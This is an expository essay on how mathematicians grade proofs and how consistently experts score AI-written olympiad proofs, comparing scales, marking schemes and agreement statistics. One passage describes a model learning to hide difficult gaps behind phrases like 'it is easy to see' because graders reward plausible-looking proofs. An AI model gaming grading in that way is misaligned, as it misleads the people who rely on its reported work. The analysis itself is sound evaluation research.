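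In 7 of those 19 cases, the mathematician worked through one example and saw that the reasoning would hold for any other, which is close to a proof. The other 12 are harder to defend. In four of them the mathematician saw a pattern in several examples, in six the mathematician looked for a counterexample and didn't find any, and in two the mathematician relied on a single example. One mathematician, for instance, had to judge whether 3 raised to any even power, plus 1, leaves remainder 2 when divided by 8. The mathematician computed 3² + 1 = 10 and accepted the claim, which is true but isn't proved by one example.

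Those 12 cases could undermine Hamami's account, because the readers didn't break the inferences into familiar rules, but the cases don't settle the matter. Weber didn't ask the participants whether they felt certain, and suggests that they may only have wanted a high degree of confidence before reading on. None of them was a number theorist, and they spent at most 20 minutes on each argument, whereas a referee might spend weeks. The study also doesn't show how they judged the 122 assertions they accepted in silence, more than half of the total.

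### Whether mathematicians share a standard

Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether one argument from undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. The mathematicians disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to call it valid, and people who called it invalid were more confident. The sample is far larger than Weber's, so the disagreement can't be a quirk of one department. The study shows that mathematicians don't always apply the same standard, but it used only one argument, so it can't show how often this matters.

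The mathematicians in Weber and Czocher's study strongly agreed that typical proofs using standard methods were valid, but disagreed about controversial methods, such as inferences from a picture. These results suggest that mathematicians will mostly agree on whether a model's conventional proofs are valid, unless the proofs leave out too much.

Graders who agree that a proof is basically right may still score it differently. In Moore's *Mathematics Professors' Evaluation of Students' Proofs* (2016), four professors scored seven student proofs out of 10, and on most of them the highest and lowest scores differed by at least 3 points. The professors had to judge how serious each error was and what misunderstanding lay behind it. With only four professors in the study, the size of the gap could easily be different with other graders. Olympiad graders face the same difficulty when they have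 to decide how many points to deduct for a missing justification.

In a study published in 2018, Miller, Infante and Weber tested directly whether the author's identity changes a proof's score. Nine mathematicians from one American university read proofs of three elementary propositions, including the one about 101!. The researchers had written a complete version of each proof and an incomplete one that omitted small pieces, such as the definition of a new variable. The mathematicians first read the incomplete proofs as the work of a colleague, prepared for a lecture. They then read the same texts as the work of a student, alongside or followed by the complete versions, and scored them out of 10. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* (2021), Davies, Miller and Infante reanalyzed the interviews.

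Most of the mathematicians accepted the proofs when they came from a colleague, and five said the gaps weren't much of a problem. One said that a gap in a textbook proof was good because students would have to think about why the step works. The mathematicians were more critical when the same text came from a student. One said that professors should be able to get away with more, and admitted telling students, "I can do that, but you can't."

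The mathematicians did not apply the stricter standard uniformly. One would have given full marks to both versions of the 101! proof unless the class was learning notation. Three said they would be more lenient in an examination than on homework, because a student under time pressure may know a step without writing it down. All nine said their expectations about technical detail affected the grade. If they had been asked to mark the proof without being told what it was for, they would have lacked much of the information they used to decide.

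The interview design probably exaggerates the effect of authorship. Everyone first read the proof as a colleague's, and the interviewer then said the same text came from a student and asked about it again. That invites people to change their minds, and a second reading may be more critical regardless of who wrote the proof. The interviews do show that these mathematicians openly regard the author as relevant. A study that gave different readers the same proof under different names would better measure how much the author's identity influences them without their noticing.

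In Weber's interviews, six of the eight mathematicians said they would check a student's proof differently from a colleague's, and four were more inclined to assume that a dubious line was wrong if a student had written it. One explained that giving every student the benefit of the doubt would make it impossible to finish grading.

Journal referees can place similar trust in authors, since they usually know who wrote a paper. Greiffenhagen's interviewees described this trust as limited. Authors have it only in areas where they have a track record, and can lose it by publishing sloppy papers. When the American Mathematical Society tried hiding authors' names from referees in the 1970s, some people objected that this would make refereeing impossible. The society introduced the practice at two of its journals about fifty years later.

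### When the author is a model

All of this trust depends on readers inferring, from what the author wrote, what else the author could have written. When a good mathematician writes "it is easy to see", readers conclude that the writer has seen it and could explain it if asked. One of the nine mathematicians did not object to a student's jump from "n² is even" to "n is even", because someone who wrote the rest of the proof "wouldn't say it without understanding it".

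There is a good argument that this inference is weaker for language models. Mathematicians learn what they can leave out over years of being asked by teachers and referees to fill in missing steps, and a bad omission can damage their reputation. A model learns largely from finished proofs, where "it is easy to see" replaces the argument, so it can learn where such phrases usually appear without being able to supply the missing steps. Training could make this worse if graders accept plausible gaps. A model that skips the difficult step would then sometimes earn as much reward as one that proves it, and more than one that tries to prove it and makes a visible mistake. Omissions would tend to fall where the proof is weakest, which is the opposite of what readers expect from an expert.

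No participant in the experiments on mathematicians described here was told that a model had written a proof, so the experiments don't measure how much weaker the inference is for models. The difference surely varies. A model that reliably proves hard theorems in some area can usually fill a routine gap there, and its past results are evidence of this just as a person's are. But developers replace models much faster than mathematicians change, and a new model may leave out different things from the last one. A reader can ask a model for a missing step with almost no effort, whereas Wiles's referees needed a summer of emails to get missing steps from him. If the added argument is correct, it closes the gap, whether or not the model had the argument "in mind" when it wrote the proof.

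The opposing view is that a proof should be judged only by its text, because its validity doesn't depend on whether a Fields medalist or a model wrote it. Hamami's two conditions for an acceptable gap concern the reader's knowledge and the time available, not the author. Weber cites several researchers in mathematics education who think that people shouldn't judge a proof by its author's authority. Judging the text alone is also fairer when comparing systems. First Proof's referees weren't told which system had written a solution, so they had only the text to go on when they decided whether a gap called for minor or major revisions.

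The reply is right about what makes a proof valid, but it doesn't describe how people read proofs. A referee who fills a gap doesn't need the author's reputation, but one who accepts the gap because it looks routine is relying on something outside the text, such as trust in the author, and that is less reliable when the author is a model. Judging the text alone therefore takes more work than readers usually put into human papers, and graders working quickly may say they are ignoring the author while still trusting the proof as they would a colleague's.

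For proofs by models, it is safer for a grader to fill each gap that matters, ask for the missing argument or record the gap as open. Weber's mathematicians could do the last of these. When four of them couldn't tell whether one assertion in argument e was justified, three declined to give a verdict and the fourth called the proof "probably valid" but wanted more time to confirm it. Argument e was a valid proof, adapted from a published one. A form that offered only "correct" and "incorrect" would have hidden their uncertainty from anyone using the labels.

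## How competition proofs are scored

Competition graders score proofs numerically, so they must decide how many points to deduct for a gap, whereas the mathematicians in Weber's study only had to say whether a proof was valid. Several teams that score model-written proofs use the scale of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), but usually not its grading procedure.

### The seven-point scale

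Under the IMO's *Regulations*, each contestant receives a whole number of points from 0 to 7 on each of six problems, so a perfect total is 42. The points don't rise evenly with the work done. In *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025), Evan Chen describes working in both years as a coordinator, an official IMO grader. On a 2024 problem about a snail crossing a grid of hidden monsters, most scripts scored 0, 1 or 7. The single point was for the idea behind the easier of two cases.

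The scoring deliberately favors complete solutions over partial progress. The *Regulations* of a smaller contest with similar scoring state that one complete solution will generally be worth more than progress on several problems. The IMO also gives an honorable mention to anyone who misses a medal but scores 7 on at least one problem. A student without a medal who scores one 7 and five zeros therefore gets an honorable mention, while one who scores 2 on every problem, for a total of 12, does not.

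### Marking schemes and coordination

The coordinators write a marking scheme for each problem before they see any student's work, and the Jury, made up of the national team leaders, approves it. According to vEnhance, the coordinators start by trying the problem themselves. For the snail problem, they classified essentially all the optimal strategies, so they knew roughly what any correct solution would look like.

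Planning was harder in 2025, when vEnhance worked on a problem about functions. The team spent a lot of time arguing about a deduction that, as far as vEnhance knows, never applied to any script. The marking scheme also didn't cover some mistakes that students made. One student's construction was right except for a single value, and another's final answer was too low because of a small, fixable calculation error.

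After the exam, a team's leader and deputy leader mark their own students' work, and the coordinators mark it independently. Two coordinators then meet the team's representatives to agree on each score. If they can't agree, they go to the captain for that problem and then, if necessary, to the chief coordinator. The Jury settles anything still in dispute. vEnhance describes the meetings as friendly, but repeats the joke that the process is an "organized fight" with leaders as defense attorneys and coordinators as prosecutors. In 2024, no dispute came close to reaching the Jury.

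In these meetings, leaders and coordinators settle how big a gap is and how many points to deduct for it. A leader can argue that a student's missing line is obvious, and the coordinators can answer that they have deducted a point for the same omission all day. In 2025 the scheme for vEnhance's problem was so harsh that vEnhance several times had to call over the problem captain to assure a leader that it really was that strict. A 6 therefore depends on what the coordinators agreed to deduct for a gap that year, and a different group could reasonably have deducted more or nothing.

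### Scales for model-written proofs

Ma and colleagues used the 0–7 scale throughout ProofBench, their set of graded proofs, even for Putnam problems, which are officially marked out of 10. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes from known solutions. Experts judged about 85% of the schemes reasonable and of high quality, so roughly 22 of the 145 problems have a weaker scheme.

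One of these schemes is for a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root. It gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, 2 points each for two intermediate results, and 2 for a final lemma. Other rules can then lower the total. A proof that doesn't justify the reduction can get at most 6, a proof with a flawed lemma can get at most 5, and a proof with a minor gap loses 1 point. The grader still has to make judgment calls. If the rest of the proof earns full marks, a partial proof of the lemma earns 1 of its 2 points, for a total of 6, but if the grader calls the same partial proof "flawed", the total is 5.

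*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler guideline for IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems. A proof is Correct (7 points), Almost (6 points, for minor errors), Partial (1 point, for a mostly incorrect proof with some relevant results) or Incorrect (0 points). Human graders could still give any whole number from 0 to 7.

Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, graded 90 model-written solutions to problems from IMO shortlists, the lists of candidates from which the Jury picks the contest. They used four levels because they expected graders to be less consistent on the 0–7 scale and to need considerably more time. A 4 proves everything required, a 3 omits one non-trivial part, a 2 contains a few non-trivial facts but no coherent proof, and a 1 contains nothing useful. The graders also marked where each error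 occurred, labeled its type (circular reasoning or a calculation mistake, for example) and added a short comment. To compare these grades with olympiad scores, Mahdavi and colleagues convert them with a formula:

olympiad score = 2 × grade − 1

The grades 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 1, 3, 5 and 7, so even a worthless solution gets a point.

Other datasets record only whether a proof passes or fails. This is quicker, but as Mahdavi and colleagues point out, it ignores partial credit.

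### One proof on four scales

Consider a classic exercise, which is to find every positive whole number n for which n⁴ + 4ⁿ is prime. Suppose a model writes this:

> For n = 1 the value is 5, which is prime. If n is even, the value is never prime. If n is odd and greater than 1, let b = 2^((n − 1)/2), so that 4ⁿ = 4b⁴. Then n⁴ + 4b⁴ = (n² − 2nb + 2b²)(n² + 2nb + 2b²). The smaller factor equals (n − b)² + b², which is at least 4 because b is at least 2. So the value is not prime, and n = 1 is the only solution.

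Every sentence is true, but the model leaves out the short reason for its claim about even n. If n is even, n⁴ and 4ⁿ are both even, so their sum is an even number greater than 2.

A ProofBench-style marking scheme might give 1 point for the even case, 3 for the factorization, 2 for showing that the smaller factor is greater than 1, and 1 for checking n = 1. The proof would then get 6 points. Under Luong and colleagues' guideline, it would probably be graded "Almost", which is also worth 6.

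The proof doesn't quite fit Mahdavi and colleagues' definitions. It isn't a 4 because it doesn't establish everything required, but it isn't a 3 either because the part it omits is trivial. A strict grader will choose 3, which converts to 5, and a lenient one will choose 4, which converts to 7, since no grade converts to 6. Pass-or-fail grading forces the same choice with more at stake, because a grader who insists on a reason for every case has to fail the proof.

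| Scale | Grade | Share of full marks |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 with the marking scheme above | 6 | 86% |
| Four levels (Luong and colleagues) | Almost | 86% |
| 1–4 with error notes (Mahdavi and colleagues) | 3 or 4 | 71% or 100% |
| Pass or fail | fail or pass | 0% or 100% |

A model that omits one such case in every proof could therefore score anywhere from 0% to 100% on a benchmark, depending on the scale and the graders. At the IMO, it might well get 7 points if the coordinators considered the even case too obvious to need justification.

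Suppose the model instead explains the even case but stops after the factorization, without showing that the smaller factor is greater than 1. This gap is more serious, because every prime p can be written as 1 × p, so a factorization doesn't prove that a number is composite unless both factors exceed 1. The marking scheme gives this version 5 points. Luong and colleagues' guideline has no level between 6 and 1, so a grader who keeps to its four levels will probably give it 6, the same as the first version. A strict grader using Mahdavi and colleagues' scale gives both versions a 3, although the written comments would show the difference.

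### Proofs by an unexpected route

A complete proof should get full marks even if its method isn't in the marking scheme. Ma and colleagues told their experts to treat the scheme as a detailed reference, not a rigid checklist, so that they would credit other valid methods. Checking an unfamiliar argument takes longer, but the result is clear if the argument is sound.

An unfamiliar, incomplete argument is much harder to score. Suppose another model handles the odd numbers in the exercise by looking at remainders. If n is odd and not a multiple of 5, then n⁴ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 5 and 4ⁿ leaves remainder 4, so their sum is a multiple of 5. For n greater than 1 the sum is also larger than 5, so it isn't prime.

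This settles four-fifths of the odd numbers but leaves out the odd multiples of 5, such as n = 5, where the value is 1,649 = 17 × 97. The factorization handles all the odd cases at once and makes the remainder argument unnecessary. The remainder argument matches none of the checkpoints in the marking scheme above. One grader might give it 2 or 3 points because what it proves is true and relevant, and another might give it nothing because it doesn't lead to a full proof.

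Mahdavi and colleagues identify the same difficulty for model graders. To give fair partial credit, a grader needs to know whether the attempted approach can be completed, and knowing a different solution isn't enough. IMO coordinators can discuss an incomplete solution with one another and with the student's team leader. A single expert scoring a model's proof has less help, and no one argues on the model's behalf.

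### Partial credit for models

Students at the IMO have four and a half hours for three problems. A student who finds the right idea with ten minutes left can write it down without finishing the proof, and a point or two is a fair reward for that progress.

Models often fail differently from students, submitting text that looks finished but has an unsupported or false claim where the difficult step should be. Mahdavi and colleagues' seven error types include invented facts, circular reasoning and proof by example, but none covers a solution that is left unfinished. A grader who gives a finished-looking but flawed proof 3 points for its true parts is rewarding work that a student might also have written, but the rest of the proof is misleading in a way that an openly incomplete solution isn't.

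Totals can also hide how many problems a model solved. In 2025, an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think got 65.7% of the points on the harder half of IMO-ProofBench, or 138 of 210 points on 30 problems, according to Luong and colleagues. That total could come from 19 complete proofs and five scores of 1, or from 23 proofs that each lost a point, with none complete. The difference matters to anyone who wants to rely on the proofs.

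Partial credit is useful for comparing weak models, because pass-or-fail grading would give nearly all of them zero on hard problems. But it may help less than one would expect, because many solutions get zero even when partial credit is available. Mahdavi and colleagues also collected 385 solutions to 2025 olympiad problems from MathArena, an independent project whose human judges score on the 0–7 scale. So many had scored zero that the researchers kept only about one in seven of the zeros to balance the data. I think the best compromise is to report the number of 7s next to the total score.

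### Official and self-arranged grading

The IMO doesn't publish its marking schemes, so anyone else who scores an IMO proof has to use a different one. In an online discussion a few weeks before the 2025 contest, Joseph Myers therefore argued that developers who wanted scores comparable with the students' should already have been asking the organizers to have coordinators mark their models' proofs after marking the students' work (Myers and Buzzard, 2025).

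Google and OpenAI each announced 35 points that July, for solving five of the six problems completely. In *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025), Luong and Lockhart of Google report that IMO coordinators graded the company's proofs by the criteria they used for students. They quote the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming the score. According to a note at the end, the IMO confirmed that the answers were complete and correct, but its review didn't cover the system or the model behind them. OpenAI arranged its own grading by three former IMO medalists, who had to agree on the scores.

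Some coordinators were unhappy with how companies sought their approval. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to evaluate proofs on the spot. The coordinator contrasts this with real coordination, which uses confidential marking schemes and discussion with leaders, problem captains and other coordinators. In *IMO 2025* (2025), another grader called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best" if they meant consulting a couple of individual coordinators.

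Neither grader names a company, and Dolinar's confirmation suggests that Google's arrangement was more formal than a conversation at a party. The difference probably didn't affect these scores much, because both companies published their proofs and a complete proof should get 7 whoever grades it. One reader who read both companies' solutions to three of the problems thought all of them would most likely get full marks. Official grading would matter much more for a score such as 3 or 4, which depends on the confidential scheme and on how coordinators treated similar scripts.

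Even official grading doesn't make the comparison with students fair. The IMO publishes students' scores even when they are zero, but in 2025 a company could keep its model's bad result private. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl points out that models often write several solutions and submit the one they rate highest, which is like letting a group of students confer and hand in their best attempt. Riehl also quotes Dolinar as saying that the IMO could not validate the companies' methods, including whether any person had helped.

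The first perfect AI scores came from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote), in 2026. According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, AI developers received the problems only after the students took the exam and had to submit their solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu sent its solutions to the IMO organizers for grading and describes its 42 points as officially certified. Huawei announced the same score for its system, Celia, but press coverage doesn't identify the graders.

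Xiaohongshu's certificate covers the proofs, as Google's did, and readers can easily credit them to the wrong system. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, attributes the score to the model dots-note-3.0. But van Weelie (2026), in *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview*, explains that the company had built a special system around a branch of the model. This system wrote proofs and used tools to evaluate and improve them. The model that the public could download in August was a different version, without that system.

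Others tested models on the 2026 problems without involving the IMO. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, announced that four more models had scored 42 out of 42 in a test Das ran. *deepseek wins imo gold on 12 cents*, by the coding-tool company Cline, reports a test of eight models in which two others, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, scored the proofs from 0 to 7 with the writers' names hidden. Hiding the names prevents favoritism but doesn't make model graders as strict as the official ones, who gave the Nemotron system a lower score that year than model graders had.

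## How often graders of AI-written competition proofs disagree

Two graders of the same AI-written proof usually agree on whether it is basically right, but they often give it different scores. In the studies that report figures, pairs of graders reached the same pass-or-fail verdict about 90% of the time. They gave identical scores on the 0–7 scale only a little more than half the time, though their scores were usually within a point of each other. Different pairs graded different proofs under different rules, which affects these figures as much as the graders' skill does.

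### Agreement on whether a proof passes

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains the largest set of verdicts. Six language models wrote 5,062 proofs for 1,010 competition problems, and thirteen graders marked each proof as correct or incorrect. All the graders had competed at the IMO or reached the final stages of selection for a national team. They marked 43% of the proofs as correct.

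Graders passed a proof if it would earn at least 5 out of 7 points. A proof lost about a point for each easily fixed computational slip, missed edge case that was easy to settle, or skipped step that needed little reasoning. Graders had to fail a proof that called a non-obvious step trivial, left out heavy algebra, generalized from a pattern without proving it, or cited a theorem they couldn't find with a quick online search.

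About a tenth of the proofs had two graders, whose verdicts matched 90.4% of the time, with a margin of error of 2.6 percentage points. If each grader passed 43% of these proofs, chance agreement would be about 51% and kappa about 0.80, which is high.

Dekoninck and colleagues also used the agreement rate to estimate how often a single grader is wrong. Suppose each grader errs with probability p, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so:

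0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This gives p of about 5%. The assumption of independence is doubtful, because experts probably tend to overlook the same errors. If both graders wrongly passed the same 4 proofs in every 100, they would still agree about 90% of the time, but each would be wrong on about 9% of the proofs. The 5% is therefore better read as a minimum.

### Agreement on the number of points

Ma and colleagues gave 41% of their 435 proofs, or about 178, to more than one of their five graders. The scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time, so the graders differed by at least two points on roughly 22 proofs. This was despite a marking scheme for every problem and a calibration phase in which the graders aligned their judgments and agreed on rules for unusual cases.

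In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had two experts score 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). The two scores were identical on 28 solutions (58%), one point apart on 13, two points apart on 4 and more than two points apart on 3.

The researchers took correct solutions and planted errors that would cost a chosen number of points, rather than using ordinary model-written proofs. This could make grading easier, since every flaw corresponds to something in the marking scheme, or harder, since the set contains few of the hopeless attempts on which any two graders would agree.

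In a separate check, two experts scored 50 solutions into which a language model had deliberately inserted errors. They gave identical scores 51% of the time and never differed by more than one point. Compared with the other pair of graders, they gave identical scores less often but were within one point of each other more often.

Ospanov and colleagues also report quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for ordered scores. Ordinary kappa treats a 6 against a 7 as no better than a 0 against a 7. The weighted version squares the distance between the scores, so a three-point gap counts nine times as much as a one-point gap:

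weighted kappa = 1 − (observed squared disagreement / squared disagreement expected by chance)

It was 0.76 for the first set of solutions and 0.78 for the second, so on this measure the two are nearly the same.

### What the 2025 olympiad scores reveal

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known grading of AI-written competition proofs, MathArena's evaluation of models on the 2025 USAMO. Eleven models attempted each of the six problems four times, producing 264 solutions. Four graders with national-team or team-selection experience each took three problems, so two people independently scored every solution. The USAMO doesn't publish marking schemes, so the team checked solutions posted on a mathematics forum and used them to write its own. The graders also practiced on three problems from the previous year.

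Petrov and colleagues didn't publish an agreement rate, but their table of average scores implies a minimum. Each entry is the average of eight scores (four attempts, two graders), rounded to one decimal place. If the graders gave only whole points, an entry of 0.0 means that all eight scores were zero, because a single point would raise the average to 0.125 and the entry to 0.1. Of the 66 entries, 39 are 0.0 and one is 7.0, the maximum, so the two graders gave identical scores on at least 160 of the 264 solutions, or 61%.

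The same table contains some disagreements. For example, the model o3-mini averaged 0.1 on the second problem, so one grader must have given an attempt one point and the other none.

The minimum of 61% is higher than the 58% that Ospanov and colleagues measured, but this doesn't mean MathArena's graders are more consistent, because seven of the eleven models scored below 5%. Only one of those seven models' 168 solutions got full marks.

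### How grading has changed since 2022

A few years earlier, *NaturalProver* (Welleck, Liu and colleagues, 2022) used a different method to evaluate model-written proofs. Fifteen mathematics students at the University of Washington, from undergraduates to doctoral students, judged proofs of theorems from ProofWiki, an online collection of proofs. They marked each step for correctness, usefulness and several kinds of error, then rated the whole proof from 0 to 5, with 4 or 5 counting as correct.

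Later projects recruited people with competition experience, wrote marking schemes or explicit rules for passing a proof, and held practice rounds before the real grading. In the pilot for the Open Proof Corpus, four experienced graders marked about 300 proofs, roughly 35% of them twice, and the team rewrote unclear instructions afterward. Later graders also had fewer things to judge. Whether a step is "useful" depends on who might use it, and Welleck and colleagues counted an incorrect step as useful if it gave a good hint.

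Each of these changes probably makes graders more consistent, but the projects made them together, so it is hard to tell how much each one helps. The proofs being graded also changed. The 2022 proofs came from a version of GPT-3 whose best variant had only 32% of its proofs marked correct, and a disorganized proof by a weak model can be harder to judge than a well-written one.

| Study | Graders | Proofs with two or more graders | Scale | Same score or verdict | Within one point | Kappa |
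|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov and colleagues | 4 | 264 | 0–7 | At least 61% (from averages) | – | – |
| Dekoninck and colleagues | 13 | About 500 | Pass or fail | 90.4% | – | About 0.80 (estimated) |
| Ma and colleagues | 5 | About 178 | 0–7 | – | 87.5% | – |
| Ospanov and colleagues, errors planted by people | 2 | 48 | 0–7 | 58% | 85% | 0.76 (weighted) |
| Ospanov and colleagues, errors planted by a model | 2 | 50 | 0–7 | 51% | 100% | 0.78 (weighted) |

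### Why the percentages can't be ranked

The 90.4% for pass-or-fail verdicts looks much better than the 58% for scores out of 7, but the same pair of graders could produce both numbers. Suppose two graders score ten proofs like this:

| Proof | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Grader B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

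The two graders give identical scores on 4 of the 10 proofs. They agree on 8 if scores are grouped into four levels (0–1, 2–3, 4–5 and 6–7), and on 9 if a proof passes with 5 points or more. Their scores are also within one point of each other on 9 proofs. Agreement on the same scores therefore ranges from 40% to 90%, depending on how it is measured. If a proof needs 6 points to pass, the graders agree on 8 proofs instead of 9, because their scores for proof 7 then fall on opposite sides of the pass mark.

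Converting grades between scales can also mislead. When Mahdavi and colleagues convert their four grades to olympiad points, neighboring grades are two points apart. Two graders "within one point" of each other on the converted scale have therefore given the same grade, whereas on the original 0–7 scale they may have given a 6 and a 7.

Obvious failures raise agreement even more. If the two graders above also score 20 blank or worthless proofs and both give them all zeros, their exact agreement rises from 40% to 80%. Something like this happened in the 2025 USAMO grading. Even after removing most of the zeros from their MathArena data, Mahdavi and colleagues found that always guessing the most common grade would be within one point of the real grade 56% of the time. A figure such as "87.5% within one point" therefore means little unless the reader knows how varied the scores were.

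Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it can be very low when nearly all the scores are the same, even if graders usually agree. This is known as the kappa paradox. Reporting the distribution of scores alongside raw agreement and kappa would solve most of the problem.

Models have since improved, and many proofs now score near the top of the scale. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-5.5 got 98% of the points on the 2026 USAMO, while the best model available before the 2025 contest had scored just below 5%. Two graders will agree on most flawless proofs, so raw agreement could be high again. But the hard part is now telling whether a convincing proof contains any mistake, and the older studies provide little evidence about how well people agree on that.

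### How discussion and help hide disagreement

An agreement rate measures independent judgment only if the graders worked separately. Calibrating graders beforehand is legitimate because it teaches them the same rules, but discussing particular proofs before scoring them hides the disagreements the rate should measure. The graders for the Open Proof Corpus shared a channel where they could resolve ambiguities. This was sensible for producing good labels, but some of the 90.4% agreement may come from graders seeing the answers to each other's questions.

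After the first several hundred proofs, the grading page showed these graders a summary by the language model o4-mini, with up to four possible problems in the proof. The graders said this made them faster and better at finding errors. To test for bias, Dekoninck and colleagues compared how often o4-mini's own verdicts matched the graders' before and after the change, and found no significant difference. This is some evidence that the graders weren't copying the model's verdicts, but two graders may still have agreed with each other more often because both had read the same list of suspected errors.

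Letting graders decline a proof has a similar effect because it removes some of the cases on which people would disagree most, though it also prevents careless guesses. Dekoninck and colleagues' graders could abstain if a proof was too convoluted or outside their expertise, and Welleck and colleagues' students could skip a theorem if they didn't understand it or its reference proof.

About a fifth of the double-graded proofs in the Open Proof Corpus come from the pilot, which was graded before the team improved the instructions. So agreement on the later proofs may have been higher than the overall 90.4%, unless the pilot's four experienced graders were more consistent than the others.

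MathArena changed its method for the 2026 USAMO. A jury of language models scored the solutions, and people then reviewed each one. The final scores were very close to the jury's, but the reviewers started from those scores, so this isn't comparable with agreement between two people who grade separately.

### What graders disagree about

None of these studies counts its disagreements by cause, although some give an idea of which causes matter.

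Most disagreements about whether a proof passes seem to arise because one grader missed an error. The coordinator of the Open Proof Corpus reviewed its conflicting verdicts and concluded that most arose this way, so clearer instructions wouldn't have prevented them. One of the corpus's examples shows how easy an error can be to miss. For positive numbers a, b and c whose product is 1, the model DeepSeek-R1 correctly shows that a certain quantity is at least 3 − S/3, where S is the sum of the cube roots of a, b and c, and that S is at least 3. It then concludes that the quantity is at least 3 − 1 = 2, which doesn't follow, because 3 − S/3 is at most 2 when S is at least 3.

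This is backward, because a larger S makes 3 − S/3 smaller. If the numbers are 8, 1 and 1/8, their cube roots are 2, 1 and 1/2, so S is 3.5 and the proof gives a lower bound of only about 1.83. A grader who checks that each inequality is true and sees the expected 2 at the end can easily miss that the inequalities don't combine to prove it.

Graders can also notice the same gap and disagree about its size. Welleck and colleagues' guide to errors illustrates skipped steps with a proof that goes directly from "x is not a multiple of 3" to "x³ leaves remainder 1 or 8 when divided by 9". The claim is true, because x is 3k + 1 or 3k − 1, and expanding the cube gives a multiple of 9 plus or minus 1. Under the rules of the Open Proof Corpus, a proof loses about one point for skipping a step that needs little work, and fails if it omits heavy algebra. Expanding a cube is probably closer to the first,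 but a tired grader who had to do it on paper might disagree.

The pass mark can turn a small disagreement into opposite verdicts. A proof with two minor flaws gets 5 and passes. If the proof also omits a step, a grader who considers the step obvious still gives it 5, while one who counts the omission as a third minor flaw gives it 4 and fails it.

To limit such differences, Dekoninck and colleagues told graders how to treat a step that a model called trivial. The models were told not to skip steps, so graders were to assume that a model that skipped one couldn't prove it. This rule makes graders more consistent, but it is also a decision to be strict, and a team with a more lenient rule would have labeled some of the rejected proofs correct.

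Marking schemes replace some of these decisions with others. MathArena's scheme for the first 2025 problem, which concerns the digits of nᵏ written in base 2n, gives 1 point for a formula for each digit, 3 for rearranging it, 2 for bounding it and 1 for finishing. A solution doesn't get the last point unless it proves that nᵏ has at most k digits, which follows in one line from nᵏ < (2n)ᵏ. If a solution refers to "the k digits of nᵏ" without proof, a grader who follows the scheme literally will deduct the point, but one who treats it as a guide may not. Disagreements of this kind are usually worth one point, which is consistent with Ospanov and colleagues' first set, where 13 of the 20 differing pairs of scores were one point apart. The three largest gaps seem more likely to come from one expert missing an error or judging a central step very differently.

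A grading scheme is less useful when a solution uses an unfamiliar method. On the geometry problem in the 2025 contest, 9 of the 44 attempts were correct, and all 9 relied on long algebraic calculations instead of geometric ideas. Most of the failed attempts also relied on calculation but didn't explain the steps coherently. When a solution didn't fit the scheme, the graders awarded points where they thought it appropriate, which is fair to the model but depends more on the individual grader's judgment.

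Unclear writing worsens every other cause of disagreement, because graders first have to agree on what the proof claims. Petrov and colleagues describe some models' solutions as chaotic, with several unrelated ideas mixed together. On the fifth problem, the model QwQ correctly worked out that every even number satisfies the condition, then gave only 2 as its final answer. Graders could reasonably disagree about whether this is a slip in presentation or a wrong answer.

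The clarity of AI-written proofs still varied between models in 2026. MathArena's graders found GPT-5.4's proofs consistently easier to follow than those of other models. Qwen3.5-397B often left out important details, and GLM 5 wrote long paragraphs that were hard to parse. If agreement depends on clarity, graders will agree less often on some models' proofs than on others', and a single agreement rate for a whole benchmark will hide this. Reporting agreement separately for each model would be an easy way to test this.

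### Whether an agreed score is more accurate

Adjudication always makes the labels more uniform, but its effect on their accuracy depends on how often the person who settles a dispute is right.

If two people grade the same 1,000 proofs and each makes independent mistakes on 5% of them, each gives about 50 wrong verdicts. They disagree on about 95 proofs and are both wrong on 2 or 3. An adjudicator who settles the disagreements and is always right would leave only those 2 or 3 wrong verdicts, and one who is right 90% of the time would leave about 12. An adjudicator who is right only half the time would leave about 50, as many as a single grader, though the labels would look more authoritative.

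Adjudicators should do better than chance on pass-or-fail disputes. If most of these disputes arise because a grader overlooked an error, as in the Open Proof Corpus, the grader who found it can point to the line, and a mistake such as a backward inequality is much easier to see once someone has said where to look. The evidence from the Open Proof Corpus is limited, because one coordinator, who was also one of the paper's main authors, decided what had caused each dispute.

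The process also favors the stricter grader, who can point to a specific fault, while a grader who accepted the proof can only report finding none. This helps when the fault is real, but it could also fail a proof over a harmless omission. Huang and colleagues reviewed errors that models claimed to have found in proofs with full marks, and many were serious, but others were minor or unfounded. Human objections are presumably more reliable, but an adjudicator still has to check them.

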